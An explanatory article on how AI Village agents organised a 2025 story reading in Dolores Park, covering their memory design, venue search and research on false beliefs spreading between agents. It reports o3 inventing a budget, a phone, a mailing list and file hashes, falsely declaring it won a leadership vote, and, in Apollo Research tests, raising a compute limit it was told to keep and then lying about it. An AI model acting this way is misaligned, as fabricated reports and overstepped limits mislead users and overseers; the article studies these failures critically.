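# How AI agents in the AI Village organized a public event in San Francisco

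## What the AI Village is and how its agents worked

On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear a branching science-fiction story called *Resonance* and vote on what happened next. A team of AI agents had written the story, publicised the reading and found the woman who read it aloud. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* (2025) called it the first event that AI had organised, though AI Digest staff and members of the public helped, and the agents had some luck.

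The agents belonged to the AI Village, an experiment in which several agents pursue a shared goal over weeks while anyone can watch online. An agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) running in a loop that lets it operate a computer, send messages and keep notes between sessions. AI Digest, which also makes demonstrations and explainers of current AI systems, runs the Village. Sage is the organisation behind AI Digest, and the programmer Simon Willison describes it on his weblog as a non-profit loosely affiliated with the effective altruism movement.

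The idea for the AI Village came from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* (2025), he proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal in its own way, and streaming the process. Kokotajlo recalls in *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025) that he suggested this to Sage in August 2024. AI Digest tried a much smaller version, with four agents that shared one goal and ran for about two hours a day.

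Kokotajlo later gave the project $100,000. He argues that the designers of most AI tests break the problem into steps beforehand, while the Village's agents have to work out the steps themselves and may recruit people to help, which most tests do not allow. AI Digest's staff give a similar reason in their newsletter, AI Village. They write that a standard benchmark can show whether a model solves a coding problem, but not what it does with a computer, an internet connection and an instruction to raise money.

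### The set-up in spring 2025

For most of the event project, the team consisted of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI Digest swapped in stronger models during the project as companies released them. GPT-4.1, which wrote the first version of *Resonance*, left in May, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, briefly took its place before Opus 4 arrived.

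Adam Binksmith, the founder of AI Digest, described the agents' setup in *The AI Village*, a July 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Each agent had its own Linux computer, rented from a cloud provider, with a web browser and a Google account for email and documents. The agents could not see each other's screens or notes. They shared information through a group chat, or by email and shared files when they could get these to work.

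Visitors to the website could write in the same chat. They gave advice, sent the agents on errands and sometimes tried to talk them out of following their instructions. AI Digest kept the chat open from April to August 2025, partly because the agents of that time needed help. Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* (2026) that they were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they "needed hand-holding to get anywhere". The agents could also email strangers without AI Digest's approval, which they now need.

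The agents had no bank account or payment card and could not speak. They did not have the passwords to their Google accounts, because viewers of the live stream would have seen any password an agent used. An agent that Google logged out had to ask the operators to log it back in, either in the chat or by writing to a help-desk address.

The agents did nothing outside the running hours, so an email that arrived in the afternoon stayed unread until the next session. AI Digest has lengthened the day several times since, and the AI Village newsletter's FAQ lists eight hours each weekday. In mid-2025, when the agents ran for two hours a day, Binksmith put the cost of running the models at about $3,000 a month.

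### How an agent acted and remembered

A language model takes in text and images and produces text. To let it operate a computer, AI Digest's server runs a cycle:

1. The server sends the model a prompt. It contains a description of the agent's situation and tools, the agent's own notes, recent messages from the chat, and the agent's latest actions with the reasoning that it wrote down at the time.
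2. The model replies in a fixed format that names one tool and how to use it, for example a click at certain coordinates, some text to type, or a message for the group chat.
3. The server carries out the instruction on the agent's computer and takes a screenshot.
4. The server adds the screenshot to a new prompt, and the cycle starts again.

The agent therefore works from a series of still pictures and has to locate a button in one of them for every click. The Claude models did this fairly well. Earlier models from other companies often missed the button, and AI Digest gave them an extra function that returns the coordinates of an item on the screen. The agents could also type commands directly to the operating system without using the pictures, but Binksmith said they seldom did.

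During a computer session, the agent could see all of that session's screenshots and its own reasoning, but these did not carry over to the next session. The agent instead relied on its memory, a plain text file that it wrote for itself. In the version Binksmith described in July 2025, the agent could add a line to the file after each chat message or computer session. When the file grew too long, the same model shortened it and chose what to keep. The prompt at the start of the next session included this file.

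In 2025 the operators announced each goal once, in a chat message, and put no reminder of it in the standing instructions. To still be working on the same event a month later, an agent had to keep the goal in its notes every time it rewrote them. The agents did this in both of the first two projects, which Binksmith found notable. The notes could hold useful judgments as well as tasks. For example, Opus 4 at one point kept a list of which visitors were helpful and which were not to be trusted.

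But nothing in the design checked whether an agent's notes were true. If an agent wrote down something false, it read the claim again in the next session along with its true notes, and if it had announced the claim in the chat, the other agents could copy it into their notes too. An agent could correct an error when it rewrote its notes, but only if it had come across evidence of the error by then. Agents could also lose useful facts. Binksmith mentions agents that drop their Twitter account from their notes and never post again.

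In the current Village, the software prompts an agent to write up its notes after every 40 actions, the standing instructions include the goal, and the agent can query a searchable record of the Village's past. None of these aids appears in Binksmith's 2025 description, so the current design is a poor guide to what the event's organisers could remember.

### The charity goal of April and May 2025

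The agents' first assignment was to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. The original team was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1. They chose Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements, and later added the Malaria Consortium for European donors. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, a total of $1,984.

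Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much of the public-facing work. It set up the fundraising page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and held a question-and-answer session. Tekofsky, who works for AI Digest, judged it the best performer without qualification. The total raised is a weaker measure of skill than it looks, since people may have donated because they enjoyed the experiment. Binksmith said that people generally helped the agents because they liked them.

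Four weaknesses showed up in those weeks, and all of them matter for the event that followed.

The agents were bad at deciding what was worth doing. They wrote planning documents, progress trackers and reports instead of raising money, until the operators urged them to stop. Binksmith pointed out that they were all in a group chat and could write to each other there. The agents agreed to ban Google Docs, but then began writing documents in the word processor on their own machines, where no other agent could open them.

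The agents repeatedly had trouble sharing files with each other. An agent would set a document so that anyone with the link could read it, and its teammates would still get an error page. According to the summary on AI Digest's page for the charity goal, this problem continued until the campaign ended. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which joined in late April, shared one image with the others through LimeWire, a file-sharing service.

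The agents also started tasks without checking whether they had what they needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank donors by email, wrote the message, and then made up an address to send it to. A person had to explain that the address was not real and that troubleshooting would not help. This is a small case of fabrication, usually called hallucination, in which an agent states that something exists or has happened when it does not or has not.

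Much of the web blocks automated users, so an agent that has to open accounts to publicise something will run into this problem early. Reddit suspended o1's account while the agent was still building up the reputation it needed to post about the campaign. The Claude models declined to tick boxes declaring that they were not robots.

During the campaign, some visitors helped the agents and others distracted them. Binksmith reported in *Introducing the AI Village* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used ChatGPT to make a profile picture for its Twitter account after a visitor suggested it. Other visitors got the agents to play Wordle, watch cat videos and teach mathematics in Spanish.

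### Kinds of human help

To call the agents "autonomous" leaves open who did what, and people helped them in several different ways.

The *operators* are the AI Digest staff who set the goals, run the software and sometimes message the agents. An *operator instruction* is a message from them that changed what the agents did, whatever its wording. For example, Binksmith phrased a remark about Google Docs as a suggestion, but the agents treated it as a rule. An *operator provision* is something the operators supplied, such as the computers, the email accounts, a restored login or a person to film the reading. A provision can determine whether a plan works without changing the plan.

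A *visitor* is a member of the public who wrote to the agents in the open chat. Most gave information or ideas, good and bad, which the agents had to act on. A *volunteer* is someone outside AI Digest who did physical or practical work for the agents without pay. The *facilitator* is the volunteer who read the story aloud in the park and ran the votes. One person could move between roles, as when a visitor offered to make a phone call for the agents.

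Binksmith says the operators send one to four steering messages a week, besides the one that announces a goal. That figure describes the Village in 2026, when the models were stronger and the chat was closed, so it may not apply to May 2025.

### Sources and their limits

Most of what is known about the event comes from AI Digest, which ran the Village. Its staff could see every screen and message, and they wrote openly about failures in their recap, including embarrassing ones. But they had an interest in the result, since the Village depends on donations and public attention. The recap is also a comic narrative and leaves out many dates.

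AI Digest also keeps a page for each goal. The page for the event, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, has a day-by-day account by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model, with a warning that it might contain inaccuracies. The warning is needed because the account conflicts with other sources. It dates o4-mini's arrival to Day 48, which is 19 May, but the site's timeline gives 22 May. It also puts the audience at about 25, while the recap gives 23. The messages from operators and visitors that the page reproduces, each with its author, day and time, are more dependable.

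Larissa Schiavo, the event's facilitator, described the evening soon afterwards in *PRIMARY HOPE* (2025). She had learned of the event from a tweet the day before it took place. She knew most of the people who came, and she had been working with Eleos AI Research, a group that studies whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration. She is a good source for what happened in the park and for the emails she received, but she did not directly observe the weeks of planning.

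There was only one Village, its team changed over time, and the public could interrupt at any moment. Christine Kozobarich, who followed its later runs and wrote about them in the magazine *Asterisk*, describes herself as an outside field observer (Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*), and the evidence as a whole can fairly be called field observation. It can establish that an agent sent an email or that an operator stepped in, but what would have happened without the operator is a matter of judgment.

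### Day numbers and hours

AI Digest's pages number the days in two ways. Its timeline counts every calendar day from 2 April 2025. Binksmith's FAQ gives 1 April as the Village's start date, but 2 April fits all the later day numbers. When the operators set the charity goal again on 2 April 2026, they also told the agents that it was the Village's first anniversary, according to AI Digest's page for that goal.

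The event recap appears to count only the days on which the agents ran. According to the recap, the operators ended the venue search "by day 20" and the whole project took 26 days. Both figures fit a count of weekdays starting on 14 May. The agents were then on a break between goals and, according to the timeline, were already turning to the event.

| | Date in 2025 | Timeline | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|
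| Charity goal begins | 2 April | Day 1 | – |
| Story goal begins, by the timeline | 16 May | Day 45 | day 3 (inferred) |
| Operators end the venue search | 10 June | Day 70 | day 20 |
| Reading in Dolores Park | 18 June | Day 78 | day 26 |

Tekofsky's recap of the charity goal mixes the two ways of counting days. She puts Gemini 2.5 Pro's arrival on day 23, which is correct by the calendar, but o3's on day 13, which should be day 15 by the same count.

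Clock times on the goal pages seem to be in Universal Time, which is seven hours ahead of San Francisco in summer, but the day numbers follow the California date. A message marked "Day 78, 02:52" was therefore sent at 7:52 p.m. San Francisco time on 18 June, during the event.

The timeline also gives each goal a total in "agent hours", which appears to be the approximate running time rather than a sum over all the agents. The event goal has 48, which matches its 24 weekdays at two hours each. A goal in late September 2025 has 15, which matches five days at the three hours then usual, although six agents were taking part. Some other totals are a few hours higher than this calculation gives. The recap's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been running for over 200 hours is inconsistent with the timeline, whose totals add up to only 126 by the day of the reading and 170 by the end of the next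 goal.

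## Choosing the goal and searching for a venue, May to June 2025

### Where the goal came from

The agents' first plan after the charity campaign was a social media project called "One-Million-Reach", which they began preparing on 10 and 11 May while no operator was supervising them. According to AI Digest's *Unsupervised agents look back on their previous goal*, o3 set up folders and a sheet for assigning tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted the agenda for a first meeting. Gemini 2.5 Pro could not get into Google Drive and sent its slogan ideas through the chat. The agents dropped the project within days.

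On 12 May the operators gave the agents a break. o3 suggested that they take turns writing a story, and they continued into the next day, passing 160 sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary on *Holiday*, AI Digest's page for the break, quotes some terms the agents invented, including "Resonance Echoes" and "Prismatic Governance". Both "Resonance" and "Prismatic Governance" reappeared in the story for the event.

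The agents had reached sentence 154 when Binksmith joined the chat on 13 May and asked them to discuss their next big goal. He passed on viewers' suggestions: build a website about AI safety, play Pokémon, write interactive fiction (a story whose readers choose what happens next), or organise a physical event for 100 people. According to the same summary, the event was his favourite.

According to AI Digest's shorter recap, the staff asked the agents what they wanted to do, and the agents were keen to create an interactive story. The staff "gently pointed out" that this was a rather modest project for a team of advanced models. The agents then proposed combining the story with the 100-person event, an idea someone had suggested on Twitter. They settled on this plan on 14 May.

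The agents combined the two ideas themselves, and they had been writing fiction for two days before anyone asked them for a goal. But an operator suggested an event and favoured it, and the staff discouraged the smaller plan. The agents would probably not have chosen a public gathering in San Francisco if the operators had accepted their first answer.

On 15 May, Binksmith told the agents that he had put the goal on the website as "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person" and asked whether they wanted any edits. The wording specified the number of guests but no date or budget.

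### The team and the story

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on the project throughout. The fourth team member was first GPT-4.1, then o4-mini, and finally Claude Opus 4.

AI Digest gives two dates for o4-mini's arrival. The correct one is probably 19 May, because the goal page reproduces a message stamped Day 48 in which Binksmith tells o4-mini that it had joined the Village that day. Opus 4 replaced o4-mini three or four days later, on 22 May according to the goal page or 23 May according to AI Digest's timeline.

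Sonnet wrote the outline of *Resonance* on 14 May, and GPT-4.1 wrote the scenes, with three points at which the audience would decide what happened next. The recap omits Sonnet's outline, crediting GPT-4.1 with writing the entire story in the group chat and Sonnet with turning it into Google Slides.

The agents wrote the story quickly but had trouble keeping track of the draft. When o4-mini arrived and tried to share it, nobody could find it in Google Drive because the text was split across several documents. o4-mini said the story was about 4,500 words long, although it had never opened the draft. Binksmith replied that a newcomer did not need to know all the answers, but that made-up ones would confuse the viewers and the other agents.

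One of Binksmith's instructions may have made it harder for the agents to maintain a single draft of the story. On 14 May he had asked them to stop using Google Docs to share and record things and to rely on their memory instead. This was good advice for progress reports, but a long story with several branches needs one agreed copy that everyone can open.

Gemini worked on the pictures. One image generator it tried was very slow and another returned errors, but a third, DeepAI, produced several portraits of the main character. Gemini then tried to share an image in the chat using a standard method of sending files as text, which turns the file into a long string of letters and digits, but the chat cut the string off. Gemini emailed one picture to the other agents, who did not use it. AI Digest's staff found the rest on Gemini's computer after the event.

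### Looking for a room without money

o3 led the search for a venue. On 15 May it looked at Peerspace, a website for renting event spaces, and the agents picked out three places priced between $460 and $920. When the question of payment came up, o3 answered that it would charge "the shared Agent Village credit card". Binksmith told the agents in the same session that no such card existed, and they began to talk about crowdfunding and selling tickets.

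The recap says that o3 invented a budget and started the search because of it. The card and the budget may be two descriptions of the same fabrication. Even after Binksmith's correction on the second day of the project, the agents pursued venues they could not pay for. Sonnet later began negotiating with a venue by email and only then learned that the price was $7,500. AI Digest's page for the event goal identifies the venue as The Melody SF and gives the quote as $7,500 to $15,500. The lower figure is nearly four times what the agents had raised for charity in their entire previous project.

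The agents looked at free rooms too, and ran into other obstacles there. The table lists the venues that AI Digest's pages name.

| Venue | Terms the agents found | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Three spaces on Peerspace | $460 to $920 | No money |
| The Melody SF | $7,500 to $15,500 | No money |
| County Fair Building, San Francisco | Free option, seats 280 | 30-day application window |
| San Francisco Public Library, Mission Recreation Center, Salesforce Tower's Ohana Floor, LinkedIn InCommon | Approached as possible hosts | Permits, non-profit status or lead times |
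| Oakland Public Library | Free room | Closes at 5:30 p.m. on Saturdays; event planned for 7 p.m. |

The goal page groups the four venues in the fourth row together, so it is unclear which venue had which requirement. The non-profit status was 501(c)(3), named after the section of the US tax code that covers charities. An agent cannot meet a requirement like this by searching more or writing better emails, because an organisation has to apply in its own name.

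o3 found the County Fair Building on 16 May. If the 30-day window meant 30 days' notice, an application by 19 May would have been early enough for Wednesday 18 June, when the reading took place. But the agents had not settled on a date that early, and at one stage they were planning for a Saturday.

AI Digest counted eight emails to venues over the whole project. o3 sent one, Sonnet sent three and Opus 4 sent four, although Opus joined more than a week after the agents chose the goal. The agents searched for about 20 working days of two hours each, so they sent roughly one email every five working hours.

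Problems unrelated to the venue took up some of the remaining time. On the day Opus arrived, Gemini got stuck trying to end a computer session and sent more than 40 messages saying it would now stop using the computer, until Binksmith stepped in. Later, the agents spent days looking for a mailing list that o3 had made up.

AI Digest's staff blame o3 for much of the delay. They write that it made up a budget, a phone and a contact list, and that the other agents tended to accept such claims and copy them into their notes. They suspect the search would have gone "a lot better" with one of the Claude models in charge.

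That is plausible as far as speed goes, since a Claude model would probably have written to more venues in the first week, when the lead times still mattered. But the two Claude models sent seven of the eight emails, and the team didn't get a room from any of those seven. Sonnet also negotiated over a venue without first asking the price. The team would have had no money and no organisation to sign for it under any leader.

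### The phone call to the library

The Oakland library did not answer the agents' emails. As the planned date came closer, Opus concluded that someone would have to telephone.

None of the agents could phone the librarian, because they could not speak or listen. An agent would have needed one program to turn its text into speech, another to turn the librarian's speech into text, and an internet phone service to connect the call. The agents could in theory have set all this up on their computers, but AI Digest says the average person would find that intimidating too.

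Opus recognised that it could not make the call. Sonnet emailed the operators to ask them to make it. o3 insisted that it was handling it and presented itself as the team's caller.

Ten minutes after Sonnet's email, a visitor in the chat offered to phone the library. While the visitor and the agents were working out what to say, the visitor pointed out that the agents could book the room online instead. The agents had found out when the room closed but had missed the online booking.

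The visitor's offer to make a call would have given the agents an ability they lacked, but they could have found the information about online booking themselves.

The agents started to book the room online, but AI Digest reports no completed reservation. A reservation probably would not have solved the problem, because the room closed an hour and a half before the time the agents had planned for a Saturday event. They would have had to move the event earlier or choose a day when the room stayed open later.

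AI Digest uses the phone call as its clearest example of differences in situational awareness, meaning how well an agent understands its own circumstances and abilities. Its staff observe that the Claude models invented far less than o3 and were better at taking in information that could improve their plans. With only four agents, this is an impression rather than a measured relationship. Still, the case shows how a false claim can cause practical problems. Sonnet got help within minutes because it said exactly what was missing. If the others had relied on o3, they would have been waiting for a call that it could not make.

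o3 went on making the claim after the search for a room had ended. Schiavo, who agreed in mid-June to read the story aloud, asked the agents whether they could speak to her on the phone. o3 kept insisting that it could call her, and at one point that it had a cell phone and that its name was Olivia Zhao. She suspected that this was impossible but pressed the point to see what would happen. The call never came.

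### Accounts the agents could not open

The visitor had solved the problem with the library, but the agents still wanted a way to phone other venues that did not answer their emails, and they could not count on a person being there to help next time. They tried to open accounts with every service that seemed relevant, including Zoom, Google Voice, TextNow (which provides phone numbers over the internet) and Twilio (which lets software make calls and send messages). Gemini was still trying to get into TextNow after the team had stopped looking for a venue.

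The agents had managed to set up their own accounts on Twitter, the design site Canva and the shared text editor Etherpad. Whether they could open an account depended mostly on what the service required at registration.

Some services asked for a phone number or personal identification. o3 prepared an invitation on Partiful, a website for organising parties, but could not pass the text-message check. Checks like this were circular for the team because they required a phone, and the team wanted an account in order to get one.

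Other services asked users to prove they were human. The Claude models hesitated to tick the "not a robot" box, as they had during the charity campaign. Most of the agents also failed the picture puzzles in which users select every image of a bus or a traffic light. Visitors coached them through some of these tests.

AI Digest links the agents' failures at the puzzles to their generally weak grasp of images, citing the crude pictures they drew for the event. Drawing a picture and recognising one are separate skills, so the drawings are weak evidence of this link. A later model with better vision might solve the puzzles, but it would still have no phone number or identity document of its own, and an honest model would still have reason to leave the box unticked.

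*Agents of Chaos*, a study from early 2026 by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, found similar difficulties with email accounts, which the Village's agents had received already set up. The study gave several agents their own computers and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks, partly to find out how they could be made to fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, stored notes and messaging services. Some used Claude Opus 4.6 and others used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

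The researchers encouraged the agents to set up their own email. For an agent called Ash, which used Kimi K2.5, this went as follows:

1. The researchers spent considerable time giving Ash access to a web browser, with advice from Cursor, a separate AI programming assistant.
2. Ash tried to register for an account on its own and failed.
3. Ash searched for email providers, and it and the researchers chose ProtonMail together. Ash could not finish the registration, so the researchers stepped in.
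4. Ash then could not log in, because its browser tool did not work properly with ProtonMail's website.
5. The researchers and Cursor looked for programs that could send and receive email by typed command, and worked through further problems until one of them ran reliably.

The first email from Ash arrived the next day. Shapira and colleagues attribute the difficulty more to Ash's lack of a procedure for the whole task than to any single technical obstacle. They describe reliable self-configuration as the exception, though one agent did set up an email service by itself over several hours, researching providers and correcting its own mistaken assumptions.

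The comparison with the Village is limited because Shapira and colleagues used different software and models, describe the set-up as background to a study of security failures, and did not measure how often registration succeeded. In both projects, however, people had to arrange the agents' access to a service before the agents could use it. The Village's operators had set up email accounts for the agents before the search began, and the agents could not have written to venues without those accounts.

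Shapira and colleagues also describe a scale of autonomy that fits the phone call. An agent at the second level, where they place their own agents, can carry out well-defined parts of a task by itself. An agent at the third level can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person. Sonnet's email to the operators was an example of third-level behaviour, but one good request does not show that Sonnet would reliably ask for help.

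### The instruction to use a park

By the second week of June the agents still had no venue. Shortly after the session began on 10 June (day 20 in the recap, Day 70 on the goal page), Binksmith told them to stop spending time on the search, pick a public park, skip the permit, and concentrate on getting people to come.

The detail about the permit appears only in the goal page's AI-written summary, which does not reproduce the message itself.

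The instruction replaced the agents' plan and settled the question of a permit. The agents no longer needed a budget, a booking or a reply from a venue, but they still had to choose the park.

The agents could have thought of a park much earlier. On 16 May o3 had searched the websites of San Francisco's Recreation and Parks department for free venues, but the venue it found was a building. The agents learned nothing in the following weeks that they needed for holding the event outdoors. They had eight days to find an audience, and a decision in May would have given them several more weeks.

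o3 responded to the instruction at once and chose Dolores Park.

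## The contact list that never existed

With a park chosen, the agents could start looking for guests. Sonnet made a sign-up form and began tweeting about the event. According to AI Digest's recap, o3 then brought up a 93-person mailing list that did not exist. It also claimed to have a "personal alumni slack", a chat group for former students, which did not exist either.

o3 told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then tried to recover the 93 contacts.

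The empty file may have made the mistake harder to correct, because an agent that found it would have seen the right title with nothing underneath, as if someone had deleted the contents.

### Searching and rebuilding

The agents spent hours searching Google Drive for the list as a CSV file, a simple text format for tables. According to the AI-written summary on AI Digest's page for the event goal, o3 also reported SHA-256 hashes for files that were not there. A SHA-256 hash is a string calculated from a file's contents, which people use to confirm that a copy is complete. It can't be calculated without the file, so o3 either invented the hashes or took them from something else.

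A hash would have suggested to the other agents that o3 had handled the file, and they had nothing to compare it with. Checksums were also typical of o3. AI Digest's profile of the agent, *o3*, mentions that it produced "evidence bundles" with SHA-256 checksums during a later project on poverty.

Several people repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. Opus eventually tried to rebuild it from the addresses in its mailbox, which were those of the agents themselves and the help desk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venue contacts. o3 later added some San Francisco media outlets, the only addresses on any of these lists that might have brought in guests.

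On Friday 13 June, Binksmith wrote to the agents in the chat after hearing that they believed their sign-up form had received responses that were then lost. He told them "categorically that this is incorrect". He thought one of them had hallucinated this and all of them had then recorded the claim in their memories. His message does not mention a mailing list, but the goal page presents it as part of the same story, so the agents' belief had probably changed as they passed it on.

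### When the search began and how long it lasted

AI Digest's two accounts disagree on the dates. The recap says o3 invented the list after Dolores Park was chosen on 10 June, and that the agents spent "four days straight" searching for it. The goal page has them already referring to the list on 3 June.

The recap's version fits Binksmith's message, since four working days from 10 June end on 13 June. By the goal page's dates, the agents believed in the list for at least nine working days. They may have mentioned it in early June and searched for it in earnest a week later. But the goal page includes the 13 June message in its entry for 3 June, so that entry evidently combines several days and is weak evidence of when the list first came up.

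In AI Village's review of 2025, Tekofsky writes that the list took up more than eight hours of every agent's time. Four sessions of two hours make eight hours, so her figure probably measures how long the episode lasted. The agents also did other things on those days, such as struggling with the sign-up form on 11 June. Even so, by the recap's dates, the search went on for four of the seven working days left before the reading, and the agents had no other list of people to invite.

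### How one claim entered four memories

Binksmith's message explains the spread in outline, and the design of the agents' memory supplies the steps:

1. o3 stated that the list existed.
2. The other agents took the statement at face value.
3. Each agent wrote the list into its own memory.
4. At the next session, the agent read about the list in its own notes, beside things it had done itself.
5. The agent searched for the list and found nothing. Because its notes said that the list existed, it could treat the failed search as a sign that the file was missing.
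6. When the agents discussed the list, four memories seemed to confirm it, although all four went back to o3.
7. A correction had to enter every memory and replace the old note there. An agent that kept the note could bring up the list again and persuade the others a second time.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the same danger in general terms. It argues that an error can become a false consensus when other agents repeat and endorse it, because agents may treat agreement among themselves as evidence.

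Repeatedly shortening the notes makes the problem worse. Kozobarich observes that agents often catch a false memory within a session, while they can still check their action logs. After enough summaries, only the conclusion is left, and a later reader can't tell how well founded it was.

AI Digest's staff could see the empty file, the searches and the rebuilt lists, but why the agents believed o3 is a matter of interpretation. Tekofsky's review attributes it to "sycophantic agreement", the tendency of language models to go along with whoever they are dealing with. On The Cognitive Revolution, Binksmith said that o3 could "poison the well" for the others.

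There is some evidence that the agents were agreeable. According to AI Digest's profile of o3, other agents agreed to 96% of the 192 requests o3 made during its time in the Village, and followed through on 71%. They were not showing o3 special deference, since it agreed to all 51 of their requests and followed through on 82%. However, agreeing to do a task is different from believing a claim.

Sycophancy may not be needed to explain how the belief began, since people at work usually accept a colleague's word that a file exists. It is harder to explain why the agents kept searching after several people had corrected them. One possible reason is that visitors had often distracted or misled the agents, so they had some grounds for trusting their own notes over a stranger in the chat.

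According to the recap, the agents finally recognised that the list had never existed. The recap doesn't include what convinced them, but the timing suggests it was Binksmith's message. He reached no more agents than the visitors, who had written in the same chat, but he had more standing because the agents had learned that he was one of the people who could fix things for them.

An agent may still repeat a false claim if it writes down a correction but leaves the claim in its notes. In a later project, AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* found that Claude Opus 4.1's memory contained both another agent's false claim of an endorsement and Opus's own record of a rejection. Opus then repeated the false claim in its emails.

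### Gemini's forgotten pictures

While the agents spent days on a contact list that did not exist, they made no use of Gemini's portraits of the main character. Gemini emailed one to the others, but they ignored it and Gemini stopped trying. The operators recovered the rest from its disk only after the event, and much cruder images became the official art of *Resonance*.

AI Digest's staff contrast Gemini's lack of persistence with the search for the list. They write that some information gets into the agents' collective memory and some does not, and that they do not yet know why.

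The difference may be partly due to what the agents had to pass on. Any agent could copy the short claim about the list into its notes without having the list. To use the pictures, the agents needed the files, and Gemini's attempt to send one through the chat had failed. o3 had also told Sonnet to find the list, while nobody had to do anything with Gemini's email. This does not explain why Gemini itself forgot the pictures, but an agent whose notes did not mention a file would have had no reason to look for it in a later session.

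The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "memory update hallucination" for incorrect changes to an agent's memory, including deletions. The Village's agents stored a nonexistent contact list and also lost track of real pictures.

### How often o3 made things up

OpenAI had measured o3's tendency to state falsehoods before the event project began. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a report on tests of the two models, is dated March 2024 on the company's website. That date must be wrong, because Willison discussed the card as a new publication on his blog on 21 April 2025.

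The card gives results for two question sets. SimpleQA has about 4,000 factual questions with short answers, and PersonQA asks for publicly known facts about people.

| | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, accuracy | 59% | 36% | 47% |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 33% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 49% | 20% | 47% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 51% | 79% | 44% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1, the older OpenAI model that had been in the Village's first team, but it also answered more questions correctly. OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false, but says the cause needs more research. The figures fit this explanation if both rates are shares of all the questions, since o1 then gave neither a correct nor a hallucinated answer to 37% of them, compared with 8% for o3.

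Willison doubted that the PersonQA result deserved its headlines, and noted that OpenAI seemed to have published no further details of the test. The figures are at most suggestive for the Village, because they measure how often a model gets facts about the world wrong, while o3's false claims in the Village were about its own resources and actions, such as the budget and the phone it did not have.

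The card also describes deception tests run by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and some of these did involve o3's own actions. In one test, an agent had 100 computing credits and instructions not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, and when an administrator asked, it falsely said it had stayed within the original amount. Apollo had given the models a goal and strongly nudged them to follow it, which makes such behaviour more likely than in ordinary use. In these tests, o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 for scheming, so the results do not show that o3 was unusually prone to it.

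AI Digest compared o3 with the other agents in the Village and found that o3 had an unusual habit of inventing placeholder data and then forgetting that the data was fake. AI Village gives two examples. When o3 was asked, with a fresh memory, to open a Twitter account, it got stuck and made up a placeholder name and password. When it was asked to create a personal website, it invented a person called Alex Doe to put on it. A placeholder is harmless as long as everyone knows it is one, but the agent can drop the word "placeholder" when it shortens its notes.

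The mailing list could have begun this way, for example as an estimate in a plan, but AI Digest says only that o3 invented it "for no apparent reason". Binksmith was unsure how much o3's inventions built up through its memory and how much they came from the model itself. He also suggested that the set-up encouraged them, because checking anything took a whole computer session, while o3 could produce a confident, businesslike answer at once.

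The staff found no stated intention to deceive behind o3's claims. Tekofsky's review reports a search of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning that found 64 cases where an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. She describes o3's placeholder habit separately, among the false claims agents made without expressing that intention.

Some of o3's claims did serve its own position. It had made itself the team's leader, and visitors urged the agents to hold a public vote on this. o3 announced that it had won without looking at the responses. Sonnet checked them and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3. The agents couldn't settle the question of the mailing list this way, because they had no such record to check, and however long they searched, the file might still have been somewhere else.

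The operators removed o3 in November 2025, after months in which it had repeatedly spread false information.

### Experiments on false beliefs among agents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since reproduced this kind of spread under controlled conditions in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, testing ten models on 540 made-up claims. In the main experiment, one of six agents had instructions to promote a false claim, and the other five had to judge it for themselves. In each of ten rounds, the agents searched a small simulated web, read messages from their neighbours, stated whether they accepted the claim, and summarised what they had learned in a private memory. Agents that accepted the claim also published supporting articles that the others could find.

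When the researchers put the claims to the models directly, without this interaction, the models accepted at most 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, acceptance ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest average, at 35.1%. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Plausible claims spread more easily than absurd ones, and it is very plausible that a public event would have a mailing list.

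Halfway through, Yu and colleagues also withdrew the agent promoting the claim. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point in both models they tested. They then compared ways of preventing or correcting the belief.

| Measure | Agents accepting the false claim at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Labels on official sources | 83.4% |
| Reminder to think independently | 79.7% |
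| Articles refuting the claim | 57.1% |
| Correction sent to every agent | 27.8% |

The correction sent to every agent resembles Binksmith's message, and more than a quarter of the agents still accepted the claim after receiving it. However, the experiment is only loosely comparable to the Village. The promoter in the experiment was following instructions and repeated its claim every round, while o3 joined the search for the contact list it had invented. Most agents in the Village also had several weeks of other notes, which could have made them more or less likely to give up a single claim.

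Agents working together do not always multiply errors. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), hallucinations became less frequent as text passed through a sequence of agents, although factual accuracy and quality also declined. An agent that receives text from another can remove unsupported statements. The Village's agents could not read each other's memories, so they could not correct them in this way.

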